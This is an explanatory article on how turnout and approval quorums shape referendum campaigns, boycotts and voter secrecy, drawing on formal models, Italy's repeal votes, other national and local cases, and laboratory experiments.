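Herrera and Mattozzi prove that, for any mobilisation function with the properties they assume, a quorum lowers expected turnout if it is high enough that the status quo party no longer always campaigns. Some range of quorums also makes reform more likely to pass, and if the stakes are high enough, another range produces the quorum paradox. By their calculation, a government that wants a given turnout should therefore set the quorum at less than half that level.

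They also say that a quorum might protect the public from a committed minority that takes advantage of other people's apathy. Their model isn't well suited to testing this, because without a quorum the two parties mobilise equal shares of their supporters, so the larger side always wins and there are no false majorities to prevent. But in the model, a quorum can create false majorities. A 25% quorum lets reform pass with the support of only 41% of the electorate, while a 40% quorum defeats it unless support is at least 57.4%.

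### How much depends on the assumptions?

Some people always vote, but the model unrealistically assumes that nobody votes unless a party pays to bring them out. If the status quo party doesn't campaign, its habitual voters still turn out, which makes the quorum easier to reach and a boycott less attractive. Suppose that in the example 30% of each side always votes, and campaigns work on the other 70% as before. Turnout without a quorum is still 50%, but the status quo party now campaigns at quorums up to about 38%, instead of 16%. Herrera and Mattozzi note that with enough habitual voters and high enough stakes, both parties campaign even under a 50% quorum. This happens, for example, if 40% of each side always votes and the issue is important enough for turnout to reach 70% without a quorum.

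Habitual voters hinder a boycott only if they vote anyway. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues assume that about a quarter of people enjoy voting enough to outweigh the effort, whether or not their vote matters. But these people also care about the result, and under a turnout quorum a No vote may hurt their own side. With nine voters, a quorum of four and a two-thirds chance that any given person favours change, the model has only one equilibrium, in which 87% of supporters vote and no opponents do, even those who enjoy voting. Expected turnout is 58%, compared with 76% without a quorum. These voting rates imply that the quorum raises the proposal's chance of passing from about 75% to about 88%. So a quorum can help the side that wants change even in a model with no parties. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, reach a similar conclusion with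 another model of individual voters, in which quorums can work against the status quo and favour minorities.

If the electorate is more evenly divided, the nine-person model has three equilibria. In one, both sides vote at about the same rates as they would without a quorum. In the other two, most or all of the opponents stay at home. *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) also finds more than one kind of stable outcome when voting takes time or effort, and strategic abstention by supporters of the status quo is only one of them. In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, by contrast, the quorum and the stakes determine the result. With several equilibria, the same quorum could produce a boycott in one referendum and a normal contest in the next, depending on what voters expect each other to do. A public call to stay at home may matter largely because it settles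 those expectations. Theory alone can't show how often that happens, but laboratory tests such as *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums* (Hizen, 2014) have examined the behaviour directly.

Herrera and Mattozzi also assume that both parties care equally about the result, and they leave unequal stakes to a separate working paper. But their example can be adapted to show that opponents may stay out even when they have a lot at stake. Suppose the quorum is 40% and the status quo party has ten times as much to lose as before. It still doesn't campaign, because its chance of winning is 57.4% if it stays silent and 56.6% if it runs its best campaign. That campaign would get about 91% of its supporters to the polls, but their votes would also help to meet the quorum.

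Reformers have more at stake in many real referendums, since they often collected the signatures. If winning is worth five times as much to the reform party as in the original example, the party gets 90% of its supporters to vote. With a 40% quorum and opponents boycotting, expected turnout is then 45%, and reform passes with a probability of about 0.56. Overcoming a boycott would be much harder with a 50% quorum, because on average only half the electorate supports reform, so expected turnout cannot exceed 50% even if all supporters vote.

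The result depends only slightly on the assumption about public support. In the original example *w* is equally likely to take any value, so support for reform averages one half, and the status quo party keeps campaigning until the quorum reaches 16.3%. Herrera and Mattozzi also consider cases where one side is expected to be more popular. If average support for reform is one third, the status quo party campaigns until the quorum reaches about 17.5%. If average support is two thirds, it stops at about 13.8%. As in the nine-person example, the side that expects to lose is quicker to stay at home.

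Still, real parties have opinion polls, so they know much more about *w* than the parties in the model. Suppose everyone knows that 65% of the electorate favours a proposal. In an ordinary vote, its opponents would have little hope of winning. But if they all stay at home under a 50% quorum, the proposal passes only if 77% of its supporters vote. That would be a high turnout for many national elections, let alone a referendum, so the boycott would probably work.

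Campaigns may also affect the other side's supporters, whereas in the model each party mobilises only its own. An aggressive reform campaign might frighten opponents into voting, which would help to meet the quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi argue that their results still hold if this effect is modest. If campaigning instead discourages the other side from voting, turnout falls further and boycotts become more attractive.

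Some real results look like the model's one-sided contest. In 2003 Colombians voted on 15 questions with a 25% turnout quorum. One question, on who could stand for office, passed with 93.3% Yes votes on a turnout of 25.1%. The other 14 received about 90% Yes votes but failed because turnout was only 23.4%. Opponents may have boycotted the vote, but they may also have been few, or not have cared enough to vote. To know which, we would need evidence of what the people who stayed at home wanted, or what their leaders had told them to do.

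### What a boycott reveals about voters

A secret ballot hides how people vote, but not whether they vote. Neighbours, employers and party workers can see who goes into a polling station, and officials usually mark off names on a register. Normally this reveals little about how someone voted, because both sides turn out. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães warn that quorum rules can leave the vote no longer really secret, which allows social and political pressure.

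In a hypothetical town of 1,000 voters, 500 people support a proposal and 500 oppose it. If 60% of each side votes, 300 supporters and 300 opponents turn out, and you can't infer anyone's opinion from seeing them at the polling station. If the opponents instead organise a boycott and only 25 of them vote, 300 of the 325 people at the polling station are supporters, so anyone seen there has a 92% chance of having voted Yes. Staying at home is weaker evidence of someone's opinion. Of the 675 people who do so, 475 are opponents and 200 are supporters who didn't bother to vote, so about 70% oppose the proposal.

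The risk therefore falls mainly on supporters of change. Under simple majority rule, an employer or local leader who wants to defeat a proposal has to get people to vote No, and can't check whether they did. Under a turnout quorum, it is enough to keep people away from the polls, which is easy to check. Each supporter who stays at home out of fear also brings the boycott closer to success. Opponents who would like to vote No have a further reason to stay at home, since their neighbours will probably take them for supporters if they vote. When these opponents stay away, the vote of anyone who does go becomes still easier to guess.

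Pressure can also raise turnout. A mayor who wants a proposal to pass can send buses to collect voters without knowing what they think. Even if some of them secretly vote No, their votes count towards the quorum, which helps the mayor as long as Yes still wins a majority.

The danger is greater when the boycott and the act of voting are more visible. Once party or church leaders have publicly told their followers to stay at home, as has happened in Italy, everyone knows that people who go to the polls probably support the proposal. Postal voting makes it harder for neighbours to see who has taken part. Holding the referendum on the same day as an election helps more, provided that people receive both ballot papers together, because anyone at the polling station may have come to vote in the election. It also brings in voters whom the proposal's opponents cannot easily persuade to stay at home.

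## What have turnout quorums done in Italy and elsewhere?

Italy held more votes on policy in the last three decades of the twentieth century than any other democracy except Switzerland and the American states, and a 50% turnout quorum applied to nearly all of them. Italy is therefore the best place to see whether opponents of a proposal stay at home, and how much of a low turnout is due to them.

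Article 75 of the Italian constitution, in the Senate's English translation (*Constitution of the Italian Republic*, 2023), lets 500,000 voters or five regional councils call a vote on repealing all or part of a law. It excludes laws on taxes, the budget, amnesties, pardons and the authorisation of treaty ratification. It also sets a turnout quorum, measured against everyone entitled to vote for the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The article dates from 1948, but parliament didn't pass the law implementing it until 1970, and the first vote came in 1974.

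The words "in part" let campaigners change what a law does by striking out selected phrases. Uleri (2002), in *Referendum*, observes that the drafters probably meant the vote as a brake on parliament, and that campaigners also used it as an accelerator, to force decisions that governments were unwilling or unable to take.

### Fifty years of repeal votes

Uleri divides the referendums up to 2001 into a season of voting No, a season of voting Yes and a season of not voting. The table below uses these divisions, gives official turnout figures and adds the referendums held since.

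| Period | Ballot dates | Questions | Turnout | Met the quorum | Missed the quorum | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1985 | 4 | 9 | 78–88% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1987–1993 | 4 | 17 | 43–77% | 14 | 3 | 14 |
| 1995–2000 | 4 | 27 | 30–58% | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| 2003–2025 | 7 | 24 | 21–55% | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 77 | 21–88% | 39 | 38 | 23 |

Half of all the questions in Italian repeal referendums, 38 of them, have failed for lack of turnout. Yes led on all but one of those 38, a question in 2000 about the protection of dismissed workers. No has not won a valid vote since 1995, and since then laws have survived repeal votes only when turnout fell short of the quorum.

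The quorum is also only the last of several hurdles. By Uleri's count, the Constitutional Court examined 127 proposed questions up to 2001 and rejected 62 of them. Parliament prevented votes on another 12 by changing the law first, as it did with abortion in 1978. Of the 53 questions that reached the ballot, 18 missed the quorum, 16 were voted down and 19 succeeded. In the last of the three seasons, the court examined 74 questions, and only five ended in repeal.

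### How opponents learned to stay at home

In Italy's early referendums, people who wanted to keep a law asked for No votes and got them, most famously in 1974, when 88% of the electorate turned out and 59% of voters chose to keep divorce legal. A boycott would have gained them little because nearly everyone voted anyway.

Turnout first fell short of the quorum in June 1990, when about 43% voted on two questions about hunting and one about pesticides. On the first hunting question, 17.8 million people voted for repeal and 1.5 million against. If another 3.1 million people had voted No, the quorum would have been met and repeal would have passed by 17.8 million to 4.6 million. Opponents would have needed more than 16 million extra votes to win by voting, but staying at home was enough to block repeal, whether or not they had planned it that way.

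The first politicians to try to defeat a referendum through the quorum failed. In 1991 the Socialist leader Bettino Craxi and Umberto Bossi of the Northern League urged people to boycott a question on limiting preference votes, which let voters choose among a party's candidates. Over 62% turned out, and about 96% of them voted Yes. Yes voters alone made up more than half the electorate, so the quorum would have been met even if every No voter had stayed home. Two years later, as the old parties collapsed amid corruption scandals, turnout reached 77% and all eight questions passed.

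Both approaches were still in use in the mid-1990s. In June 1995 Italians voted on twelve questions, three of which threatened Silvio Berlusconi's television business. Opponents campaigned for No, turnout was around 57%, and No won on seven of the twelve, including those three. The ballots of 1997, 1999 and 2000 all missed the quorum. Uleri writes that many party leaders in the 1990s were better at demobilising voters than at mobilising them. The subtitle of a companion article, *On Referendum Voting in Italy* (2002), is blunter: *How Italian Parties Learned to Control Referenda*.

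The 1999 vote, on abolishing the seats in the Chamber of Deputies that Italy still filled by proportional representation, came closest to the quorum. 91% of valid votes were in favour, but turnout was 49.6%, roughly 200,000 voters short. Nearly two million people voted No. If about 200,000 opponents who abstained had also voted No, the proposal would have passed, which makes this perhaps the clearest example of the no-show paradox in a national vote.

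Parties had earlier urged abstention as a tactic, and in 2005 Italy's bishops did the same. Four referendum questions that year proposed loosening a 2004 law that restricted assisted reproduction, for instance by banning donated eggs and sperm. The bishops campaigned for people to stay away, and four days before the vote Pope Benedict XVI spoke of the wisdom of abstaining from what is hateful to God. Turnout was about 26%, so the law survived even though large majorities of those who voted wanted each change. The Constitutional Court later struck down several of the law's central restrictions, including the ban on donors.

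The vote of June 2011 is the only one since 1995 to have met the quorum. Its four questions covered nuclear power, two aspects of water services, and a law that let ministers put off criminal trials. The Fukushima accident had happened three months earlier, and Berlusconi's government was unpopular. The government discouraged people from voting, but nearly 55% did, and around 95% of them, or about 51% of the electorate, chose Yes. As in 1991, the Yes side won because its voters alone were enough to meet the quorum.

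Turnout for the five questions of June 2025 was about 30%, well short of the quorum. Four questions concerned labour law and the fifth the waiting period for citizenship. Labud and colleagues report that the labour questions dealt with subcontractors' liability for accidents, temporary contracts, and compensation and reinstatement after unfair dismissal. The government asked citizens not to take part. The prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, went to a polling station but declined the ballot papers, so she did not count towards turnout. All five questions won a majority of the votes but failed because turnout was too low.

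### Boycott or indifference?

When turnout is 30% after a government has urged abstention, most of the other 70% may have stayed home out of indifference rather than obedience. The share of Yes votes is a rough way to distinguish the two. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to vote, the result should resemble public opinion. When 90% vote Yes on a subject that divides the country, opponents probably stayed away in much greater numbers than supporters.

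The low turnout in the repeal votes of June 2022 looks more like indifference than a boycott. The five questions dealt with technical points about the justice system, and only about 21% of voters turned out, the lowest figure on record. No took between about 26% and 46% of the vote, depending on the question, and an effective boycott would have left far fewer No voters. Opponents did not need a boycott because public interest was already so low.

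In 2025 the two patterns appeared on the same day. Yes won close to nine tenths of the vote on the labour questions but only about 65% on citizenship. Many of those who voted against faster citizenship had presumably come to the polls for the labour questions, but their votes still counted towards the citizenship quorum.

### The head start

When opponents of repeal boycott a referendum, people who never vote also help keep turnout below the quorum. Suppose 35% of the electorate never votes. Turnout then can't exceed 65%, and it falls below half if slightly more than 15% of the electorate stays home on purpose. A boycott by fewer than a quarter of the people who usually vote can therefore defeat any proposal, however popular it is with everyone else.

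This head start has grown greatly since 1974, although the text of Article 75 has not changed. The table uses turnout at Italian general elections to estimate how many people are likely to vote at all. The last column gives the share of those people who must favour repeal for it to pass if every supporter votes and every opponent stays at home.

| General election | Turnout | Boycott that defeats any proposal (share of the electorate) | Support needed among usual voters |
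|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 93% | just over 43% | 54% |
| 1987 | 89% | just over 39% | 56% |
| 2008 | 80% | just over 30% | 62% |
| 2018 | 73% | just over 23% | 69% |
| 2022 | 64% | just over 14% | 78% |

The quorum required little more than a simple majority in the 1970s, but it now works like a supermajority of nearly four fifths, a threshold that no legislature ever debated. Repeal is probably even harder in practice. Rau and colleagues found that turnout was on average about 16 points lower in referendums than in elections. If that gap applied to the 2022 election turnout, referendum turnout would be 48%, and a proposal would fail without anyone boycotting it.

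The quorum is hard to blame for Italy's falling referendum turnout, because the same rule applied in 1974, when 88% voted, and in 2022, when 21% did. General election turnout also fell by nearly 30 points over roughly the same period, for reasons that have nothing to do with repeal votes. Voter fatigue may also have contributed. By Uleri's figures, Italians voted on more than three questions a year in the 1990s, twice the average for 1970 to 1999. The quorum made abstention useful to one side just as abstention was becoming more common anyway.

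### Votes without a quorum

Italy's referendums on constitutional amendments have no quorum. According to the encyclopedia entry *Referendums in Italy*, 500,000 voters, five regional councils or a fifth of the members of either house can demand a referendum if parliament passes an amendment without a two-thirds majority in each house. A Yes vote confirms the amendment. Eurac Research, a research institute in Bolzano, explains that the public may confirm an amendment without further conditions because parliament has already approved it twice.

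Nobody can gain by staying at home in such a vote, so these referendums are a natural comparison for repeal votes. Turnout was 34% in 2001, 52% in 2006, 65% in 2016 and 51% in 2020. The average is about 51%, compared with 32% for the five repeal ballots held between 2003 and 2016. Voters approved the amendments of 2001 and 2020 and rejected those of 2006 and 2016. In 2026 they rejected a fifth amendment, on the judiciary.

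In April 2016 Italians voted on whether to repeal a rule that let companies keep drilling for oil and gas near the coast until their fields ran out. Matteo Renzi, the prime minister, urged people not to vote. Turnout was 31%, below the quorum, so the repeal failed even though only about 4% of the electorate voted No. In December Renzi held a referendum on his own constitutional reform. It had no turnout quorum, so opponents had to outvote supporters to defeat it. No won with 59% of the vote, or about 38% of the electorate.

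Not all of that difference comes from the quorum. Renzi had promised to resign if he lost in December, and people treated the vote partly as a verdict on his government. *Was Mattarella worth the trouble?*, a study of how people voted, found that approval of the cabinet and agreement with the reform both predicted a Yes vote, while pessimism about the economy predicted a No. Few people felt as strongly about offshore drilling. The 2020 vote fell on the same day as elections in several regions, which would have raised turnout with or without a quorum.

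The 2001 vote had no quorum, so nobody had a tactical reason to stay away, yet two thirds of the electorate did. Removing a quorum therefore doesn't guarantee high turnout. Without a quorum, the votes of 22% of the electorate were enough to rewrite the division of powers between the national government and the regions, which supporters of quorums can fairly cite as the kind of result they want to prevent.

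### Attempts to change Article 75

The reform that voters rejected in December 2016 would also have lowered the quorum for some repeal votes. According to the encyclopedia entry *2016 Italian constitutional referendum*, turnout on a question with more than 800,000 signatures would only have had to exceed half the turnout at the last general election. Questions with fewer signatures would have kept the old rule.

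Tying the quorum to turnout at the last election stops opponents from counting people who never vote as allies. But if turnout had been the same, the change would have made little difference to past results in Italy. Italian referendums have missed the quorum on ten ballot dates, and only the 1999 vote would have met the lower one, with turnout of 49.6% against a threshold of about 41%. The 1990 vote would have missed by about a point, and the June 2025 vote, at about 30% against a threshold of 32%, by slightly more. The other seven would have fallen far short. Behaviour would probably have changed too, since a boycott that needs half of all usual voters is much harder to organise than one that needs a quarter of them, but nobody can say by how much.

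In 2019 Italy's Chamber of Deputies approved an amendment that would have dropped the turnout quorum and instead required Yes votes from at least a quarter of the electorate, but the Senate never passed it. Some of the best-known failed referendums would have passed under that rule. Yes voters made up about 38% of the electorate on the hunting question in 1990 and about 43% in the 1999 referendum.

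After the June 2025 vote, campaigners began collecting signatures for a bill to abolish the quorum. Under Article 71 of the constitution, 50,000 voters can put a bill before parliament, but they can't make parliament pass it. This is an obstacle to reform because amending Article 75, which sets the quorum, needs the consent of the parties that have learned to use it. Most of these parties expect to be in government, defending laws, at least sometimes.

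### Do other countries show the same pattern?

*Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* still provides the main estimate for Europe, which is that a turnout quorum raises abstention by more than ten points. With an effect that large, a 50% quorum would defeat a proposal that would have drawn a turnout of between 50% and nearly 60% without one.

It is harder to be sure that the quorum caused the difference, because states don't adopt quorums at random. Italy voted on 59 questions with a quorum between 1970 and 2007, the years the study covers, and many were citizens' proposals on technical matters that a government would never have chosen to put to a vote. Ireland and Denmark, which vote often and have no turnout quorum, mostly vote on treaties and constitutional changes that the large parties have already debated. Differences in turnout between these groups therefore reflect the subject,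 who called the vote and how much effort the parties made, as well as the quorum. They may also reflect how habitually people vote in general, which varies a lot between countries.

Rau and colleagues allowed for that habit by using the previous election as a baseline and found no significant link with quorum rules. Their data include countries where the government's control over the vote matters much more than the rules. A null result in such a mixed group is weak evidence against an effect, but it suggests that the ten points shouldn't be assumed to apply everywhere.

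Looking at boycotts directly avoids part of this problem. *On the determinants of referendum boycotts in Europe* (2026) collected 223 national referendums in 37 countries since 1972 and searched the press for calls to stay away. It found 61 boycotts that at least two independent sources confirmed. They were much more common where a quorum applied, and also more common in less free countries and in votes on sovereignty. (The journal published a correction to the article in April 2026.)

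These figures need some care because the study groups turnout quorums with approval quorums, although the incentive to stay at home differs between them, and wrongly describes Denmark as having a 50% turnout quorum. Only 13 of the 61 boycotts were openly meant to keep turnout down, and many had nothing to do with a quorum. In Azerbaijan and Belarus, the opposition refused to take part because it expected the government to rig the result or use it to extend its own power.

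Those 13 do follow the Italian pattern, but they didn't always succeed. In 2003 two Polish parties called for a boycott of the vote on joining the European Union, but 59% of the electorate took part and the country joined. In 2018 Romanian opponents of a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage succeeded, because only about 21% voted and the quorum was 30%. Boycotts are less likely to work when the quorum is low, but even 30% can evidently be too high if the public isn't interested.

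Governments rarely boycott referendums, because they usually call the votes themselves. The study found only six cases, three of them Italian (1991, 2011 and April 2016). In all six, someone else had put the question on the ballot and the government preferred that the vote produce no valid result. Another of the six was in 2004 in what is now North Macedonia, where opponents of new municipal boundaries had forced a vote. The boundaries were part of a settlement with the Albanian minority, and Prime Minister Hari Kostov asked people to stay at home. About 26% voted, well short of the required half, and the new boundaries stood.

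### When do opponents choose to boycott?

Peru offers a cleaner comparison because the same rule applies throughout. Kouba and Haman (2021) studied votes on removing mayors in 376 municipalities, where a removal counted only if half the electorate took part. A mayor's supporters could vote against removal or stay away. Since every municipality had the quorum, the study can't measure how much the quorum reduced turnout, but it can show what makes people choose a boycott.

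Calculation explained a good deal of the decision to boycott, which depended on how competitive the contest was and how uncertain its outcome, as one would expect from models of mobilisation. Experience and imitation explained the pattern about as well, since people followed the example of earlier votes and nearby municipalities. Boycotts were also more likely where voters could coordinate more easily, while the mayors' personal traits made no difference. These votes were about removing a mayor rather than about policy, and loyalty to a person may be easier to organise than loyalty to a law. Still, the role of experience fits what happened in Italy between 1990 and 2000, where the parties took forty years to understand what the rule allowed them to do.

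### Oregon's local taxes

Oregon's tax votes show how often a quorum can defeat local measures, such as those for schools, libraries and fire stations. An earlier version of the League of Oregon Cities' count, summarized by the Oregon Legislature, covers 936 measures between 1997 and 2003. The quorum defeated 122 of them, or 13%, and 61 of those would still have passed if enough extra No voters had turned out to meet it.

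Those 61 measures would still have won if enough No votes had been added to bring turnout up to half, so their Yes votes amounted to more than a quarter of the electorate. They are therefore exactly the measures that would have passed under a 25% approval quorum. The other 61 had won the vote with the support of less than a quarter of the electorate, so the old worry about small groups raising everyone's taxes applies more strongly to them.

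Supporters of the rule told the legislature that quorums are normal in politics, since Oregon's senate can't do business unless 20 of its 30 members are present. Republican senators later walked out several times to deny the senate its quorum, and in 2022 voters barred lawmakers with ten or more unexcused absences from serving another term. A legislature can punish absent members this way, but no democracy would want to punish voters for boycotting a library levy.

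It is less clear whether Oregonians actually boycotted. Election Updates, a blog at the California Institute of Technology, suggested that some opponents of taxes might refuse to vote for tactical reasons. Oregon votes by post, so they would only have to leave their ballots unreturned. However, turnout is low everywhere for local tax votes held on odd dates, and the counts of failed measures don't show whether people forgot to vote or chose not to.

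By October 2008, 169 measures in Oregon had won the vote but failed on turnout, according to the Blue Mountain Eagle's *Measure 56* (2008), a local newspaper article. The following month, Oregonians voted to drop the quorum for tax votes held in May and November. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 56* records 56.6% in favour. That vote was held at a general election, when turnout is high and the quorum already didn't apply.

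### Who can see you voting?

In October 2023 a Polish referendum fell short of its turnout quorum after an opposition boycott, even though it was held on the same day as a parliamentary election. The governing Law and Justice party had put four questions to voters, on subjects such as migration and the retirement age. The opposition asked its supporters to vote in the election but refuse the referendum paper. Turnout was 74% for parliament and 41% for the referendum, which needed more than half the electorate to be binding.

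That 33-point gap is far larger than the median of 0.4 points that Rau and colleagues found for same-day votes. The opposition also regarded the questions as government propaganda, so the quorum wasn't its only motive. But holding an election on the same day wasn't enough to protect the referendum, and voters had to accept or refuse the second ballot paper in front of officials and the next people in the queue.

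When opponents boycott a referendum, supporters of the change can suffer for being seen to vote, because turning out reveals their view. In June 1926 Germans voted on a proposal from the Communists and Social Democrats to confiscate the property of the former royal houses without compensation. The conservative parties told their supporters to stay away. About 39% of the electorate voted, and Herrera and Mattozzi note that 93.3% of the votes were in favour. The proposal failed because it needed the support of a majority of all eligible voters.

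Anyone who went to a German polling station that day was therefore more or less announcing a Yes vote. This might not matter in a city, but in the countryside, especially on the large estates of the east, the landowner might be both employer and landlord. Supporters of the proposal complained that landowners and nationalist associations were watching who voted. It is impossible to establish how many people this kept at home, because many rural voters would have opposed the confiscation anyway. The proposal also fell about 5.4 million Yes votes short, so pressure alone is unlikely to have decided the result.

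A boycott gave opponents of the 1926 proposal no arithmetical advantage over voting No. The approval quorum required Yes votes from half the electorate, so a No vote and an abstention had the same effect on the outcome. If the conservatives' supporters had voted No, the proposal would still have failed, and nobody could have told who had voted for it.

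## Does an approval quorum avoid the problem?

Under an approval quorum, a No vote can never help a proposal pass. The proposal needs a set number of Yes votes and more Yes votes than No votes. An extra No vote has no effect on the first condition and makes the second harder to meet. This is true at any quorum level, including the one used in the German vote of 1926.

In the earlier example, with 320,000 Yes votes in an electorate of 1,000,000, extra No votes could make the proposal pass under a 50% turnout quorum. Under a 25% approval quorum, the proposal passes with fewer than 320,000 No votes and fails otherwise. Under a 40% approval quorum, it fails however many people vote No. Opponents can lose under either approval quorum, but voting No never helps the proposal pass.

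The same is true in the nine-person electorate. If the approval quorum is three Yes votes, and you oppose the proposal and expect two Yes votes and one No from the others, you can expect it to fail whether or not you vote. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues point out that supporters have an extra reason to vote, because only their votes count towards the quorum.

So an approval quorum removes the no-show paradox. It doesn't follow that opponents will turn out.

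### Useless votes and harmful votes

A No vote can change the result only if the Yes side reaches the quorum and the No side can match it, which requires turnout of at least twice the quorum. With a 40% approval quorum, for example, No votes cannot affect the result when turnout is below 80%. If the quorum is more than half the electorate, No votes never matter, because a Yes side that reaches it already has a majority.

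Under an approval quorum, opponents who expect the Yes side to miss the quorum therefore have little reason to vote. Their abstention looks much like an Italian boycott, but Italy has a turnout quorum, so opponents there stay home because a No vote might help the proposal pass by raising turnout. Under an approval quorum, a No vote would just make no difference. People who vote out of duty or habit will often vote anyway in that case, but may well abstain if their vote could help the other side.

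Party leaders face a similar choice. If Italy had used an approval quorum in 2005, the bishops would have gained no votes by asking Catholics to stay at home rather than vote No. They might still have preferred a quiet campaign, because a loud one could have reminded supporters of the change to vote. If opponents stay away, anyone at the polling station is again probably a Yes voter, so an approval quorum doesn't fully protect the secrecy of the vote.

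### Why the models disagree

Economists have reached three conclusions about how the two rules compare. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the time and effort voting takes and about who decides whether opponents turn out.

The strongest case for approval quorums is in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2015). In its main model, voting is free and people decide for themselves whether to vote. Some favour reform, some favour the existing policy, and the rest are indifferent and abstain. Everyone knows the size of each group, but not exactly how many people will be able to vote on the day.

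With an approval quorum, voting can't hurt the side a person supports and might help it, so everyone who cares about the result votes. With a turnout quorum, there is always an equilibrium in which every opponent of reform stays at home. If all the other opponents are absent, a single No vote can't give No a majority, but it could raise turnout enough to meet the quorum.

Boycotts under a turnout quorum can lead to two kinds of mistake. In the familiar one, most people who care want the reform, but a boycott defeats it. In the stranger one, a boycott lets the reform pass even though its opponents outnumber its supporters. Suppose that 35% of the electorate favours reform, 40% opposes it and 25% is indifferent, with a turnout quorum of 30%. If the opponents all stay at home, the supporters meet the quorum alone and the reform passes. With a 30% approval quorum, everyone who cares would vote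 and the reform would lose by 40 to 35. Maniquet and Morelli think opponents are likely to make the second mistake mainly when support for reform is only slightly above the quorum. If support were far above it, they would presumably see that a boycott would fail.

Maniquet and Morelli then suppose that a lawmaker wants reform to pass only if most people who care favour it and enough people care. They prove that an approval quorum gives the right result in more situations than a turnout quorum set at the same percentage, even though the turnout quorum seems made for this purpose. The exception is 50%, where the two rules tie. The second mistake can't happen at 50%, because if half the electorate favours reform, its opponents can't outnumber its supporters.

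This proof uses a demanding test: a rule succeeds in a given situation only if every stable equilibrium produces the right result. Suppose 45% of the electorate favours a reform, 44% opposes it, and the quorum is 50%. Under a turnout quorum, the reform passes if everyone votes but fails if opponents boycott. Under an approval quorum, it always fails. The test counts both rules as failures here, even though the majority can win under the turnout quorum. Maniquet and Morelli acknowledge that someone satisfied with one good equilibrium might accept a turnout quorum.

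In the early draft of their article, Herrera and Mattozzi prove that an approval quorum leads to the same campaign spending, turnout and chance of reform as a turnout quorum set at the same percentage. In their model, opponents vote only if the status quo party campaigns, so when it doesn't, all the votes cast are Yes votes. Requiring 40% of the electorate to vote is then the same as requiring 40% to vote Yes.

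Extra No votes can't hurt the status quo party under an approval quorum, but campaigning for them costs money, and only a very large campaign would improve the party's chance of winning. In the numerical example with a 40% quorum, the party wins with a probability of 57.4% if it stays silent. To raise that probability under an approval quorum, it would have to mobilise more than 94% of its supporters, at a cost of about 2.8 for a prize worth 4. It therefore stays silent, as it does under a turnout quorum.

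Herrera and Mattozzi conclude that a turnout quorum is a less honest way to protect existing policy than a high approval quorum, because it has the same effect but looks like a neutral test of public interest. That criticism fits Italy well, because when opponents stay at home, its 50% turnout quorum requires Yes votes from half the electorate, which is more than most approval quorums require.

The two quorums stop being equivalent if some opponents always vote. If half the electorate opposes a reform and 30% of those opponents vote whatever their party does, their No votes amount to 15% of the electorate. With a 40% turnout quorum, the Yes side needs only another 25% of the electorate, but with a 40% approval quorum it still needs 40%. So at the same percentage, the approval quorum is harder to meet. This is one reason approval quorums need to be lower than turnout quorums, as they usually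 are.

Vorobyev and colleagues (2023 working paper; later version in the *European Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) return to individual voters but give each the same cost of voting. A voter takes part only if the chance of changing the result is worth that cost. Besides the trivial case in which nobody votes, they find at most two kinds of stable equilibrium, one in which all opponents of change stay at home and one in which both sides vote at least some of the time.

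The equilibria with a boycott are the same under a turnout quorum and an approval quorum because, as in Herrera and Mattozzi's model, all the votes are Yes votes. When both sides vote, the two rules can give different results, but only if voting takes little effort and one side is clearly, though not overwhelmingly, more popular. Vorobyev and colleagues calculated results for small electorates, such as seven or ten voters, and found only small differences in turnout and in the chance of reform.

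More surprisingly, they find fewer situations in which both sides vote under an approval quorum than under a turnout quorum of the same size. If ten people vote on a proposal that needs eight Yes votes, opponents never have a reason to vote. If it instead needs eight voters and a majority, everyone can vote in equilibrium. A lawmaker who only wanted high turnout would therefore do at least as well with a turnout quorum in nearly all the cases they examine.

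Vorobyev and colleagues say that free voting is crucial to Maniquet and Morelli's result. Maniquet and Morelli do discuss costs, and argue that these make abstention more attractive without giving opponents any special reason to abstain under an approval quorum. Both points are correct. A cost doesn't make a No vote harmful, but it is enough to stop people from casting a useless one. (Maniquet and Morelli also accept that the difference between the rules disappears if parties decide who votes.)

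All three comparisons use the same percentage for both rules, but legislatures rarely face that choice. They are more likely to consider replacing a 50% turnout quorum with a 25% approval quorum, as Italy's Chamber of Deputies proposed in 2019. If every opponent boycotted the vote, that change would halve the number of Yes votes a reform needs. Much of the practical advantage of an approval quorum comes from this lower threshold, whichever model is right about incentives.

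### Two laboratory experiments

The models don't settle how many people will cast a vote that probably makes no difference. In *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2015), both approval and turnout quorums reduced participation and made supporters of the existing policy much more likely to boycott the vote. Both effects were significantly larger under a turnout quorum. Voting in the experiment always had a cost, and participants could gain from it only by changing the result. The underlying model had five equilibria under either kind of quorum.

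In their 2019 experiment, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues added a small reward for voting, to represent people who vote out of civic duty. They recruited 216 students at Heidelberg University and divided them into 24 groups of nine. Each group held 48 votes. Before each vote, the computer assigned every student to the side favouring change or the existing policy, with both sides given neutral labels. The students knew the odds of being assigned to each side, but not how many people were on each.

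Each student then named the highest price, from 0 to 100 points, that they would pay to vote. The computer drew a random cost in the same range, and the student voted if the cost was no higher than the price they had named. A student who named 60 therefore had about a 60% chance of voting. Everyone on the winning side earned 425 points, and everyone who voted earned 25 points regardless of the result. On average, one student in four drew a cost below 25 and so made a profit by voting. The students took home an average of €18.50.

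Eight groups faced a turnout quorum of four voters, eight an approval quorum of three Yes votes, and eight a rejection quorum, under which four No votes defeated the proposal. Every group also voted without a quorum in some rounds. The table shows how often opponents and supporters of change voted.

| Expected support for change | No quorum (opponents / supporters) | Turnout quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
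|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 9 | 66% / 31% | 39% / 40% | 58% / 33% | 63% / 27% |
| 4 in 9 | 67% / 46% | 40% / 57% | 64% / 46% | 68% / 35% |
| 5 in 9 | 46% / 67% | 25% / 69% | 43% / 69% | 61% / 53% |
| 6 in 9 | 31% / 66% | 20% / 76% | 31% / 69% | 43% / 61% |

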